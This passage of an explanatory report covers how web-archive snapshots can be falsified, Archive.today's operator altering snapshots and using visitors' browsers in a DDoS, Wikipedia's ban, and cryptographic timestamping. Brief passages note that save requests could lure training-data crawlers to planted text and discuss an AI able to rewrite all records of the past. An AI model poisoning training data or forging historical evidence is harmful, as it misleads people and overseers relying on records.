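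### What a program reads and what a person sees

Many programs that use archived pages, including those that prepare training data, read the stored HTML without running its scripts. Kirchner and colleagues did not study such programs, so the comparison below is inferred from how the attacks work, not measured. In each case the live notice shows 14 and the utility wants the record to show 4.

| Method | Visitor to the live page | Program reading the stored HTML | Person viewing the snapshot |
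|---|---|---|---|
| Cloaking | 14 | 4 | 4 |
| Script that runs only in the archive | 14 | 14, but probably 4 at Archive.Today | 4 |
| Page that needs a script to correct it | 14 | 4, but 14 at Archive.Today and Megalodon | 4 at FreezePage, 14 elsewhere |
| File archived later, or fetched from the live web | 14 | 14 | 14 at first, then 4 |

Changes made after capture happen in the reader's browser and don't alter the stored text, so they don't affect a program that reads that text. The hash of the stored page also still matches, even though the person sees something false. In 2017, Rosenthal advised basing legal evidence and other critical uses on the stored source, not on the page as displayed. Comparing the two would expose most of these attacks.

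It would not expose cloaking, where the source itself is false, and probably would not expose a script that Archive.Today ran before storing the page. If a page's HTML contains a false 4 that a script corrects to 14, a person sees the 4 only at FreezePage, but a program that ignores scripts will read it on the live site and in any copy that keeps the original HTML. Copies at Archive.Today and Megalodon should already show 14, because both services run a page's scripts during the capture and save the result. A program that ignores scripts also gets almost nothing from the many modern pages that build nearly all their text with them. A program that runs the page in a full browser before extracting the text would see roughly what a person sees, and the attacks that fool a person would fool it too.

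Asking an archive to save a page can also bring outside crawlers to the original. Perma.cc publishes newly archived addresses through a public interface. In the week after the researchers saved their pages there, unrelated visitors made 2,759 requests to the test sites, 60 of them within an hour of a save. Most came from ByteSpider, a crawler that gathers training data for the Chinese company ByteDance, and from a crawler run by the search company Majestic. Pages saved at Archive.Today drew 262 outside requests in a week, those at Megalodon 246 and those at the Wayback Machine 95. Pages saved at the four archives without a public search function drew none.

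These crawlers visited the live pages rather than the archived copies, so they collected whatever the owner chose to send them. Anyone trying to plant text in a training corpus could easily draw crawlers to a page by submitting a save request.

### Defences and the archives' replies

Kirchner and colleagues recommend fixes for each kind of attack. Archives should apply one strict security policy to every page on their domains, including error pages, and their rewriting software should recognise addresses that a script has split up or encoded. Archives should also make snapshot addresses impossible to guess, so that a page cannot refer to a file that nobody has archived yet. To make cloaking harder, they should crawl from many machines on several networks. Lerner had earlier proposed that archives serve each original site from its own subdomain, so that browsers would again keep a page separate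 from frames that come from other sites.

Some of these repairs have drawbacks. Readable addresses that contain a date help people cite snapshots and find the one closest to a given day, and an archive cannot easily change the addresses of billions of existing captures. Archive.Today keeps only a page's final appearance, which protects best against later changes but loses the interactive maps and scripts that historians of the web want to study. The researchers do not design an archive that is both secure and fully functional, leaving that to future work.

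The researchers first wrote to all eight archives on 11 April 2025. Megalodon never replied. Archive.Today and Perma.cc responded to the full findings on the day they received them. Perma.cc called cloaking "hard to avoid" but wanted to fix the leaks from the live web. By 30 April it had sent the researchers a detailed account of its patches, and it later shared its internal incident report. Ilya Kreymer, who had warned of such leaks in 2017, wrote the patches for wabac.js, a replay program. The Internet Archive answered a reminder on 14 May that it was still considering the findings, and it later discussed possible repairs with the team.

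Replay software has continued to have flaws of this general kind. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58765* (2025), a September 2025 notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, described another one in wabac.js, separate from those in the 2025 study. The program copied part of the requested address into its error page without cleaning it, so an attacker could run code in a reader's browser by persuading the reader to follow a specially made link. Version 2.23.11 fixed this.

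The researchers presented the work again at the Elbsides security conference in *'We Have Always Been at War With Eastasia'* (2026). The abstract repeats that all eight archives were vulnerable to several of the attacks and mentions no new fixes. Perma.cc and Megalodon appear to be the only archives with publicly documented fixes, and neither fix prevents a site owner from sending the crawler a false page.

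## Archive.today: snapshots altered by the archive's own operator

Kirchner and colleagues found no way for a site owner to change an Archive.today snapshot after the capture. In February 2026, editors of the English Wikipedia found that the archive itself had changed some snapshots. In a post for WS-DL, Michael Nelson, who had traced the Reid snapshots in 2018, called this the first known case of a major web archive altering its contents deliberately and with malice.

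Archive.today started in 2012, and one person appears to run it. It handles script-heavy pages well, often captures the full text of paywalled articles, and rarely removes anything at a site owner's request. Wikipedia editors add archived copies to citations in case the original disappears, and by early 2026 English Wikipedia had about 695,000 links to Archive.today on some 400,000 pages.

In August 2023 Jani Patokallio, who writes the blog Gyrovague, published an article about who ran Archive.today and how it was funded. The names in it were probably aliases, and other people had already found all of them. By Patokallio's count in Gyrovague's *archive.yesterday*, the article drew about 10,000 readers in two and a half years. In November 2025 the press reported that the FBI had subpoenaed the archive's domain registrar, and some of the reports linked to Patokallio's article. On 10 January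 2026 the archive's webmaster emailed to ask him to take the article down for a few months. He found the email in his spam folder five days later.

### The script on the CAPTCHA page

Archive.today sometimes shows visitors a CAPTCHA, a page that asks them to prove they are human. Around 11 January, that page began running an extra script. While the page was open, the script made the visitor's browser send a search request to Patokallio's blog every 300 milliseconds, or about 200 times a minute. Each request used a random search term, so the blog's server had to run a new search instead of reusing a stored result.

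This is a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many computers flood a site with requests to slow it down or run up its costs. Wikipedia readers who followed a citation and reached the CAPTCHA took part without knowing it. Patokallio is a party to the dispute, but anyone could check this part of the account by reading the script in the page's source. A user of the forum Hacker News had described the script on 14 January, more than two weeks before Patokallio wrote about it. The attack did little damage because the blog's host charges a flat fee and ad blockers soon began to stop the requests.

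A Wikipedia editor raised the script on a technical noticeboard on 5 February. Two days later, according to Mitchsavl's *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*, editors opened a request for comment, a public discussion that ends when an editor judges what the participants have agreed. Pixel Envy quotes a summary of the three options: change nothing, remove every link, or keep the old links and discourage new ones.

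This was the fifth such discussion about the archive. Editors blacklisted it in 2013, after its owner ran an unapproved bot that added links to it, and removed it from the blacklist in 2016. More than 200 people joined the 2026 discussion. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia's servers, urged them to weigh the matter carefully. According to heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links*, it was also prepared to act itself if they could not agree. For eleven days, participants mostly argued about whether the harm to readers' computers outweighed the value of the archived pages. Patokallio's impression is that opinion already leaned towards removal.

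### The changed name

On 18 February editors produced evidence that snapshots had been altered. Nelson examined one of them, labelled 30 May 2021, of a 2012 blog post unrelated to the dispute. Below the post was a comment form from Blogger, Google's blogging service, which displays "Comment as:" followed by the name of the signed-in account. In this snapshot the name had been "Nora", an alias that the archive's operator used in correspondence, but it now read "Jani Patokallio".

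The old name probably got into the snapshot because the archive's crawler had signed in to a Google account under that alias. The alias seems to belong to a real person whose only link to the archive was a takedown request. The altered label suggests only that Patokallio was signed in when the page was saved, although Tom's Hardware's *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today over bizarre DDOS attack* interprets the change as an attempt to make Patokallio appear to have written comments on the blog. Nelson could not see what the change was meant to achieve and attributed it to pettiness. The text of the blog post stayed the same, so only the claim of fixity failed, in a part of the page that few readers would look at.

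Editors were in the middle of a long argument about the archive's quarrel with Patokallio when they noticed Patokallio's name in a series of archived articles that had no connection to either side. The name was even more out of place in the snapshot Nelson examined, which was dated May 2021, before Patokallio had written anything about the archive.

The archive soon restored the old name, but editors had already saved the altered page in Megalodon, a Japanese archive, on 19 February. Another editor used Ghost Archive to save Google search results showing that Archive.today had reverted the name. The original snapshot now shows "Nora", with no sign that it ever displayed another name.

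Megalodon had copied Archive.today's page, not the original blog, so its copy is not independent evidence of what the blog contained in 2021. But editors wanted to know what Archive.today was displaying on 19 February 2026, and Megalodon's separately controlled crawler had recorded that. Two versions of one snapshot with the same capture date cannot both be faithful. Software updates sometimes change how an archive replays a page, as Nelson had shown with Perma.cc, but an ordinary update would not insert the name of the operator's opponent into an old page and then remove it.

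The Megalodon copy was barely usable as proof, because the page was too small to read and Nelson had to search its code for the name. Archives are bad at saving one another's pages. In 2018 and 2019, Nelson saved a tweet in the Wayback Machine, then saved that snapshot in Archive.today, that copy in Perma.cc, and that one in the Wayback Machine again. Each step lost some of the content, and the last copy kept little of the tweet. He would prefer archives to exchange their WARC files, but Archive.today does not use the format and may keep only its own reworked version of each page. If archives can't exchange files, he wants a standard way to record what an archive displays, partly so that an honest archive can prove it has changed nothing.

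### The decision and the case against it

The discussion closed on 20 February. The closing statement called for editors to stop using Archive.today at once, to blacklist it as soon as practicable and to remove all existing links. It gave both the attack on the blog and the altered snapshots as reasons.

According to Tom's Hardware, editors had three ways to replace a link. If the original page was still online, they could cite it directly. Otherwise they could look for a copy in another archive, or find a source that needs no archive, such as a printed book. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that about 15 percent of the links, or roughly 100,000 citations, had no replacement.

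That loss was the main argument for keeping the archive. A citation that nobody can open is hard to check, and some editors thought the ban would damage what it was supposed to protect. VampaVampa, an editor commenting under Mitchsavl's article, argued that full copies of newspaper articles protect readers against false claims, and that the evidence of tampering came from one episode in unusual circumstances. VampaVampa also objected that the discussion had closed a little over seven hours after the report of altered snapshots. By Mitchsavl's dates, the two events were about two days apart, which is still quick for a decision about 695,000 links. Another editor saw the ban as censorship and asked why Wikipedia should care about a blogger's private feud. A reader of Tom's Hardware added that even a doubtful copy can lead to a better one.

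Mitchsavl replied that an operator who would alter pages over a quarrel with a small blog might alter others, perhaps in bulk with an automated tool. GreenLipstickLesbian, who had posted links to copies of the altered pages during the discussion, wrote that "if you ignore the evidence, you can get to any conclusion you want."

The defenders are probably right that nearly all of Archive.today's pages are accurate, since an operator has no reason to alter something like a 2016 restaurant review. But readers can't tell which pages aren't, because the operator publishes nothing that would let them check and had already undone the known changes. The risk is also highest for pages about the archive, its critics or anything else the operator cares about, and outsiders don't know what that includes. The case for removal is therefore strong where another copy exists. It is weaker for the 15 percent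 without one, where a visible warning beside the link might have served readers better than no link. However, a warning about altered text would not have stopped the script on the CAPTCHA page from using readers' browsers in the attack.

Some editors proposed a workaround, a tool that would fetch pages from Archive.today, strip out the scripts and store the result on Wikipedia's own platform. That would have protected readers' computers and prevented later changes to the text, but it would also have preserved any alteration the operator had already made.

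### Other Wikimedia projects and the global ban

The French Wikipedia soon added Archive.today to its own blacklist. An administrator on Meta-Wiki, the site that coordinates Wikimedia projects, refused to ban the archive on all of them because too many of their pages used it and one edition could not decide for the rest.

The attack on the blog continued for months. According to Patokallio, around 5 June the archive cut the requests from about three a second to one every 50 minutes, and a few days later it removed the script. Around 11 June, it began sending people who arrived from Wikipedia to the website of the *Tehran Times*, an Iranian newspaper. In response, Wikipedia stopped telling the archive where its visitors came from. An anonymous user then threatened to delete every page that Wikipedia linked to. Patokallio suspects that this user was the archive's operator but has not shown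 it.

The ban became global on 15 June, so no Wikimedia project now accepts new links to the archive or its many alternative addresses. Citation templates no longer display existing links. Archive.today is still online. For Wikipedia's readers, the redirect and the threat mattered more than the altered name, because the operator can withdraw every stored page or send readers elsewhere even if all the pages are accurate.

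### An operator compared with an intruder

Neither DW's *Digital memory at stake* (2026) nor Kirchner and colleagues report that the outsiders who took data from 31 million Internet Archive accounts in autumn 2024 altered any snapshot. This is only partly reassuring, because an intruder who changed one page in a trillion could easily have escaped notice. Editors caught the changes at Archive.today because the operator inserted a conspicuous name into pages that people were already examining. A less obvious change, such as a lead reading altered from 14 to 4 in an old water notice, would probably not have been found.

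In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardened test network in every completed run. But the models ran with safeguards off, faced no active defenders and had extra starting access because of a setup error.

After a break-in, an archive's honest staff can look for the damage, restore files from backups and tell the public what happened. None of this works when the operator made the change. In a 2023 article, Patokallio cited the archive's own FAQ as saying that it kept three copies of all text across two data centres. Those copies protect against a broken disk, but the operator controls all three. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the operator edited the stored files. A rule in the display software that swapped one name for another would have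 produced the same page without changing those files, so a hash of the stored file might still have matched.

### Fewer places to turn

Editors who remove an Archive.today link usually turn to the Wayback Machine. Heise online also names Ghost Archive as a safer choice, but that is debatable because Ghost Archive's operator is also anonymous, and Kirchner and colleagues showed that a site's owner could alter snapshots there after capture. The Internet Archive has a public staff and a long record, but a growing number of publishers are trying to block it.

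Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, counted the publishers by reading their robots.txt files. In January 2026 they found 241 news sites that disallowed at least one crawler associated with the Internet Archive, and about 80 percent of these belonged to USA Today Co. By May the count was 382 sites in ten countries, 342 of them local. heise online's *Fighting AI training* reports this as a rise of more than 50 percent. Some of the rise may be because Deck and Tameez had added crawler names to their list and checked more sites by hand.

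Some blocks have no effect. Mark Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, told Deck and Tameez that it does not use several of the crawler names that publishers ban. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) counts 23 major news sites that block one of those names, "ia_archiverbot". Some publishers do more than ban crawler names in a text file. *The New York Times* began what Graham calls a "hard block" in late 2025, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*. *The Guardian* lets the crawler in but keeps its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public interface, so the copies exist but ordinary readers have trouble reaching them.

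The Archive also seems to be complying with the new robots.txt blocks, as heise online found at *El País* and *Le Monde*, although it announced in 2017 that it would rely less on such files. Kirchner and colleagues found no such compliance in 2025, but they tested only pages that a user asks to save. A reader may therefore still be able to manually save an article that the routine crawl skips.

Publishers say they are protecting their work from AI companies, which could collect it from the archive without permission or payment. A *New York Times* spokesperson told DW that this was already happening. The Internet Archive calls such fears unfounded and quotes Deck, who found that no publisher could name a company that had done it. But Graham has confirmed that several companies at times sent the Archive tens of thousands of requests a second, enough to overload its servers, so publishers have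 some reason to worry even without proof about their own articles. Blocking the archive also hurts their own reporters. *USA Today* recently used the Wayback Machine to show how the US immigration authority had held back information about its detention policy, while the paper's parent company was shutting the archive out.

The Wayback Machine had a separate problem in 2025. Deck and Tameez (2025), in *The Wayback Machine's snapshots of news homepages plummet*, counted the snapshots it listed for the homepages of 100 major news sites. The total fell by 87 percent, from 1.2 million between 1 January and 15 May to 148,628 between 17 May and 1 October, a period of similar length. The average for each homepage fell from about 89 captures a day to about 11. That is still enough to follow most changes on an average site, but some sites may have had almost none.

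Gizmodo's *The Wayback Machine’s Snapshotting Operations Are Undergoing a ‘Breakdown’* reports Graham's explanation for the fall. Some archiving projects broke down in May for a reason that remains unclear, though he said the fault had since been fixed. The crawlers had also saved some pages that did not appear because they had not yet been indexed, a delay he attributed to "resource allocation". So during those months, a missing snapshot was poor evidence that no capture existed. Edwards reported 800 million pages a day in 2026, which suggests that overall intake is healthy but doesn't show how much of it is news.

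Even when the Wayback Machine works properly, its coverage is patchier than its size suggests. The Internet Archive cites a Pew Research Center finding that 38 percent of web pages from 2013 were gone a decade later. It also cites an analysis by its own data scientist, Sawood Alam, which found that the Wayback Machine holds about 15 percent of the pages that vanished in Pew's sample. An editor who has a dead link and can't use a banned archive will therefore most likely find no copy.

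Some Wikipedia editors want the Wikimedia Foundation to run its own archive, and Patokallio has said he hopes it will. He also thinks copyright law makes a well-run replacement for Archive.today unlikely.

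## Timestamping the Internet Archive's files in 2017

Archive.today's readers could not tell which snapshots the operator had altered, because the operator controlled every record of what the pages used to show. A cryptographic timestamp gives readers a record that the operator does not control. If somebody had published proof in 2021 that a file with a certain hash existed, a version altered in 2026 would not match the proof. In May 2017 Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer who did not work at the Internet Archive, timestamped about 750 million of its files.

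### Dating a document without trusting the clerk

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), by Haber and Stornetta of the American company Bellcore, begins with the laboratory notebook. A scientist writes dated entries on numbered, sewn-in pages and has a notary stamp the book regularly. Anyone who later removes a page or squeezes in a line leaves marks on the paper. A digital file can be changed without leaving marks, so Haber and Stornetta wanted a way to date the data itself that would work even if the dating service was dishonest.

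Suppose the Marlow Bay utility sends each notice to a service that records the time and keeps a copy. The service can read the notice, must store it indefinitely, and might lose it or record the wrong time. The utility avoids these problems by sending only the notice's hash and getting back a signed receipt, which it can check immediately. But the service could still sign a false date as a favour.

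To prevent this, Haber and Stornetta link each receipt to its neighbours. The receipt for request 500 contains the utility's hash and the time. It also contains the hash, time and customer number from request 499, plus a hash that sums up the earlier links. Once request 501 arrives, the service tells the utility who made it. Anyone who doubts the utility can ask the customer who made request 501 for their receipt, which must contain the utility's hash, and can then ask the customer who made request 502 for theirs.

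The service cannot backdate a notice, because it would have to insert the notice's hash into receipts that other customers already hold. It cannot postdate one either, because the receipt would need details of requests that have not yet come in. The only way left to cheat is to invent a chain of customers too long for even the most patient skeptic to check.

The scheme depends on customers keeping their receipts, and many would not. Haber and Stornetta therefore describe a version without a central service, in which the document's own hash picks, by a fixed pseudorandom rule, the customers who must sign and date it. If half of all customers were corrupt and the rule called for 60 signatures, a cheat would have to try about 10<sup>18</sup> hashes on average before one picked only accomplices. In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992), Bayer, Haber and Stornetta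 suggested the simpler method of printing one hash a day in newspaper advertisements, which libraries in many places would keep on microfilm.

### Signed tokens and Bitcoin's clock

*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), known as RFC 3161, made the plain signed receipt an internet standard. A program sends a hash to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed token containing the hash, the time and a serial number. Apple requires these stamps when developers sign software, according to Starling Lab's *Time for Trusted Timestamping* (2024). If a thief later steals a developer's key, the stamps separate the developer's earlier signatures from the thief's. However, the tokens are not linked to one another, so a dishonest authority, or anyone who steals its key, can produce a token for any date.

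Bitcoin is a public list of payments that can serve the same purpose as the newspaper. Computers called miners add a block of payments roughly every ten minutes. Each block has an 80-byte header containing the time, the hash of the previous header and a single hash that covers all the block's payments. To add a block, a miner must use trial and error to find a number that makes the header's own hash fall below a set limit. Inserting a payment into a 2017 block would require redoing that work for the block and every block since, while other miners kept extending the real list. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* put the cost of redoing one day's blocks at hundreds of thousands of dollars at 2017 prices, not counting competition from other miners.

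A Bitcoin transaction can include a file's hash, which shows that the file existed when a miner made the block containing that transaction. Miners set the time in the block's header themselves, but Todd considers it very likely accurate to within two or three hours, even if a sizable minority of miners cheat, and almost certainly accurate to within a day.

| Method | What a forger needs for a false early date | Precision |
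|---|---|---|
| Linked receipts | The service's help and a long chain of invented customers | Between the previous request and the next |
| RFC 3161 token | The authority's help or its stolen key | The authority's clock |
| Bitcoin | More computing power than all honest miners, for as long as it takes | Usually a few hours |

Starling Lab, a research group that works on authenticating digital records, recommends an RFC 3161 token from a reputable company unless a project must avoid trusting anyone, and notes that a project can use both a token and a Bitcoin proof. Using both makes sense for an archive, because the token would still be valid if Bitcoin failed, and a stolen key would not affect the Bitcoin proof.

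### One hash for 750 million files

Todd estimated that making a separate Bitcoin payment for each file would cost $116 million. He instead used a Merkle tree so that one payment could cover all the files.

For example, to build a tree for four files, a program hashes each file to get A, B, C and D. It joins A and B and hashes them to get AB, does the same with C and D to get CD, then joins AB and CD and hashes them to get the top hash. Only the top hash goes into Bitcoin. To prove that the third file was in the tree, its owner needs the file, D and AB. Anyone can hash the file to get C, join it to D and hash them to get CD, then put AB in front of CD and hash again. If the result matches the top hash in Bitcoin, the file was in the tree.

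Each extra level doubles the number of files the tree can hold. The Archive's 750 million files need 30 levels, because 29 can hold only about 537 million. The proof for one file therefore contains 30 hashes. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the proof takes 960 bytes, plus 30 bits to record whether each hash goes on the left or the right. Without a tree, a person checking one file would need the full list of hashes, which is 24 gigabytes.

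Someone who has a scanned book and its proof would check them like this:

1. Compute the book's hash.
2. Join it to the first hash in the proof, on the side the proof indicates, and hash the pair. Repeat with the other 29.
3. Look for the result in the Bitcoin payment named in the proof.
4. Follow the payment up the block's own Merkle tree. A sample proof that Todd published, for a file containing "Hello World!", needs 11 more hashes for this.
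5. Compare the outcome with the hash in the block's header, and read the time there.

The proof is about 1.5 kilobytes. If one letter of the book has changed, every result from the first step on will be different. To pass off another book, a forger would have to find one whose hash is already in the tree.

Todd's free system, OpenTimestamps, makes such proofs for anyone. Its servers collect hashes from many users each second, combine them into a tree and are meant to put the top hash into Bitcoin within hours. After that, users can download the complete proof and no longer need the servers. A dishonest server operator could lose a proof but could not fake one.

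### What Todd stamped

The Internet Archive publishes technical details for every file it holds, including three fingerprints of the contents. The strongest is a SHA-1 hash, an older and shorter kind than SHA-256. Todd could therefore collect hashes for dozens of petabytes of books, films, songs and programs without downloading any of them. The Archive did not object when he asked beforehand, but the project was never official. Donors gave 0.218 bitcoin towards the single payment.

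Shortly before a live demonstration, Todd found that his first run had left out one whole year and parts of two others because he had forgotten to copy some folders. The run had also missed items that lacked the date field his program searched by, and he planned another pass to catch them. Somebody who checks the stamps can detect changes made after May 2017 to stamped files, but not earlier changes or changes to unstamped files. Bitcoin Magazine therefore overstated the protection when it announced that nobody could now alter archived historical data without being noticed.

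The timestamps were least useful for web pages. The run covered the Wayback Machine's WARC files because they are stored as ordinary items. But much of the raw crawl data is closed to the public, partly because of embargo agreements, and nobody can check a stamp without the file it belongs to. A WARC file also holds many captures, and its stamp covers only the file as a whole. Todd had stamped a few hundred million files, while the Wayback Machine had captured more than half a trillion pages, images and other objects. He wanted readers to be able to download a snapshot with its own proof, which would have required the Archive's direct involvement. Aturban, Nelson and Weigle (2017) also found, in *Difficulties of Timestamping Archived Web Pages*, that replaying the same page twice may not give the same hash, which makes it harder to stamp a snapshot as readers see it.

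Even so, the stamps might have helped in the Joy Reid dispute. Screenshots of her old posts first appeared six months after the run. If the run covered the WARC file behind the January 2006 snapshot, the Archive's staff could have shown that nobody had altered that file since May, though they could not have ruled out an earlier change.

The web page for searching the stamps went offline and stayed down for more than five years. The top hash is still in Bitcoin, but it is useless without the other hashes in the tree. The Archive never adopted the scheme. Some of its staff may dislike Bitcoin, although the Archive accepts donations in it. The Archive has since put some data on Filecoin, a storage network with its own public ledger, which should have a similar effect for those files.

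### What a stamp proves

A stamp supports the claim of fixity from its own date on, and nothing else about the file.

Todd illustrated this with his own forgery. He signed a statement that he was Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's anonymous inventor, much as Craig Wright had done with a backdated key. A 2011 Wayback snapshot of bitcoin.org showed a different key from Wright's. Todd claimed that he had lost the original key in a house fire but had uploaded another to the Internet Archive a few months before Bitcoin's release. He faked screenshots showing the key there, but pointed out that a bribed or threatened Archive administrator could have added it with that date.

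A key planted that way after the stamping would stand out because the files around it had stamps and it did not. A missing stamp is a useful warning sign but not conclusive, since the 2017 run missed some files and a forger could claim that the key was among them. A key planted in 2016 would have received a valid stamp in 2017. Todd also conceded that anyone who knew in 2008 that Bitcoin was coming could have prepared fake keys and papers and obtained genuine stamps for them.

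A stamp does not identify the author, because someone who steals a manuscript can stamp it before the writer does. It also does not show when a text was first published, because the writer may have published it long before the stamp or years after it. Nor does a stamp rule out other versions. Todd notes that a stamped log is weak evidence against a colleague who denies having said something in an old chat, because someone who expected the dispute could have stamped two contradictory logs.

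Merkle trees make this trick cheap. Suppose someone wants to appear to have predicted the answers to twenty yes-or-no questions about next year. They write a document for each of the 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, put all the documents into one tree and pay for one stamp. A year later, they publish the document that came true, with a 640-byte proof that reveals nothing about the others. Similarly, the Marlow Bay utility could have stamped one notice reporting 4 micrograms of lead and another reporting 14, then waited to see which it needed.

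Haber and Stornetta offer a partial solution, which is for a company to stamp a log of all its documents at the end of every day, so that a second version would appear in the log and a missing document would leave a gap. This works only if the company has to show the whole log. It works best for documents that nobody yet knows will matter, which Haber and Stornetta call "tamper-unpredictable". For example, a utility that routinely stamps thousands of laboratory results would not know in March which one a lawyer would ask for in June, when it would be too late to change it.

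Under the EU's eIDAS regulation of 2014, a court may not reject an electronic timestamp just because it is electronic. If the stamp is "qualified", meaning that it meets technical requirements and comes from an officially supervised provider, the court presumes that its date is right and the data unchanged unless the other side proves otherwise. An RFC 3161 token from such a provider can qualify, but a Bitcoin proof can't because no supervised provider issues it. A court may still consider a Bitcoin proof. A 2024 amendment added qualified electronic archiving services, and courts presume the integrity and origin of documents for as long as these services hold them. A French litigant who saved a web page and obtained a qualified stamp for the file would therefore have a presumption that Wayback captures lack in France. That presumption would cover the saved file, but not whether the file matched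 what the site showed other visitors.

### The argument for stamping everything early

If forgery improves faster than detection, people will eventually have reason to doubt any digital record. Timestamps help because a forger could only have faked a photograph stamped in 2023 with the tools available by then, while an examiner can use the tools of 2040. Starling Lab makes the same argument for using stamps to show that a picture is older than the software that could have faked it. Stamps therefore become more valuable with time, and nobody can make one retroactively. Early stamps could also help researchers who want collections of text from before chatbots.

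A proposal that circulated in 2023 among effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, estimated the cost of timestamping the Wayback Machine's 780 billion captures. A Merkle tree has about twice as many hashes as files, and at 32 bytes each they would fill 50 terabytes, or a few hundred dollars' worth of hard disks at the time. With backups and labour, the estimate came to tens of thousands of dollars a year. For today's trillion pages, the tree would need about 64 terabytes.

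Critics replied that the disks would cost less than the rest of the work. A single engineer would cost $130,000 to $250,000 a year, and someone would have to read more than 100 petabytes to compute the hashes. At one gigabyte a second, that would take one machine over three years. The proposal's author conceded that the budget was probably too low. Todd avoided reading the files only because the Archive had already published their SHA-1 hashes.

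Others doubted the benefit, because the Internet Archive already dates its captures and was very unlikely to have backdated any. Defenders of timestamping answered that an honest archive may later come under government pressure, suffer a break-in or employ somebody with a grudge, and that some people will distrust it without good reason. The events at Archive.today have since made that answer more persuasive. But that answer also weakens the case for urgency, because a stamp made next year protects almost as well as one made now if the archive is still honest then. The author accepted part of this point too.

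Another objection is that files change for innocent reasons. If an image host recompresses its pictures to save space, none of them will match their old stamps. Supporters say the owner can produce the old version from an archive, prove its date and argue that the difference is trivial. That is reasonable, but it works only if somebody has kept the original file. Critics also noted that a missing stamp will look suspicious only once most honest people use stamps, which has not happened.

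A post on the forum LessWrong, *timestamping through the Singularity*, considers an extreme case in which an AI could rewrite all the evidence of the past, and asks how anyone could then prove that the real past had existed. Its author downloaded the index files for several collections of pirated books and scientific papers and timestamped hashes of those files in February 2024. Two of the collections hold about 90 million articles and 7 million books. For the timestamps to help, people would have to keep mining Bitcoin, keep the index files, hashes and proofs, and preserve at least one batch of the books, about 100 gigabytes. The hash functions would also have to remain secure.

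A commenter objected that an AI able to alter every physical record could also outcompute Bitcoin's miners or rewrite their disks. The author answered that each false history would still need as much computing work behind it as the real one. This is a weak reply, since an AI with that much power could supply the work. Another reader thought that such an AI would find it easier to persuade people of a false past than to forge the books. The reader argued that people who found pink unicorns in every stamped paper would assume a hoax rather than change their view of history. Both are good objections, but they apply only to an almost all-powerful forger. The ordinary reason for early stamping is to help a court or historian in 2040 judge a doubtful file from 2026, which does not depend on defeating such a forger.

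### How stamps age

A collision attack creates two files with the same hash. A preimage attack, which finds a file to match an existing hash, is much harder. Researchers published the first SHA-1 collision in 2017. Todd argued that the Archive's SHA-1 hashes were still good enough, because a collision attacker has to make both files at the same time. Gwern is more cautious, writing in *Easy Cryptographic Timestamping of Files* that timestamps on SHA-1 hashes no longer prove as much as they used to.

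Todd is right about a file that somebody uploaded in good faith in 2010, since a forger can't make a different file with the same SHA-1 hash. Gwern's caution is justified for files whose uploader had something to gain from forgery. That uploader could have prepared two contracts with the same hash, uploaded one before May 2017 and later presented the other, which would match the same timestamp.

Owners can renew a stamp before its hash function fails, but they have to stamp the document and its old certificate together, using a stronger hash function. In 1991 Haber and Stornetta proposed stamping only the old certificate. Bayer and colleagues corrected this a year later. The certificate contains only the old hash, so once forgers can find other files with the same hash, the new stamp would be equally valid for those files. Renewing the 2017 stamps would require reading all the files again,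 and only the Internet Archive has them all.

A large enough quantum computer could work out the private keys behind most signatures in use today and so forge RFC 3161 tokens for any date. It would weaken the hash functions behind ledger stamps much less, because the best known quantum method would still need about 2<sup>128</sup> steps to find a file that fits a given SHA-256 hash. In *Future-Proof Digital Timestamping*, Johnson (2021) proposes stamping an entire ledger into a newer one before the old one weakens, and repeating this as needed. Anyone checking the chain would have to know roughly when each ledger stopped being safe.

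SHA-256, on which Bitcoin and OpenTimestamps rely, scrambles its input in 64 steps, and researchers measure attacks by how many of those steps they can break. *Free State Words, Claws and Lists* (2026) describes how the record for collisions stood at 31 steps for more than a decade and then rose quickly in 2026. Researchers found two inputs with the same hash for a 36-step version and devised theoretical attacks on 38 and then 39 steps. The 38-step attack needs about 2<sup>104.3</sup> operations, or 2.5 × 10<sup>31</sup>, which would take about 800 years at 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, roughly the speed of all Bitcoin miners together. Endangering old stamps would require a preimage attack. *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding* (2026) shows that practical preimage attacks have reached 20 steps, while theoretical ones reach 45. SHA-256 stamps are therefore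 safe for now, but the jump in collision attacks from 31 to 39 steps in one year is a good reason to plan renewals.

AI has made the outlook harder to predict. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's model had found weaknesses in HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a new attack on a shortened version of the AES cipher. Neither affected systems in use. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer Aumasson (2026) thought it was perhaps more significant that the model had found no stronger attack on AES. Symmetric cryptography includes hash functions, so his argument is reassuring for timestamps, but models have improved since July. The Wall Street Journal's *AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Fears of a Bitcoin Doomsday* (2026) reported that by early December, prominent figures in digital currency and security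 were worried that AI discoveries could undermine Bitcoin's cryptography. On a Russian security news site, Antipov (2026) reported in *Мы знаем, как взломать интернет и биткоин. Но вам не скажем* that OpenAI and Anthropic were adding restrictions to stop their models from developing such attacks.

Bitcoin uses signatures to control who can spend coins and hashes to link its blocks. Somebody who broke the signatures could steal coins but could not insert a hash into a block from 2017. The theft could still endanger old timestamps indirectly. If the coins lost their value, miners would have little reason to continue, and a forger would have far less competition in rewriting the chain. People who had kept copies of the old block headers could still check their proofs against them.

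## Hashing and signing archived pages

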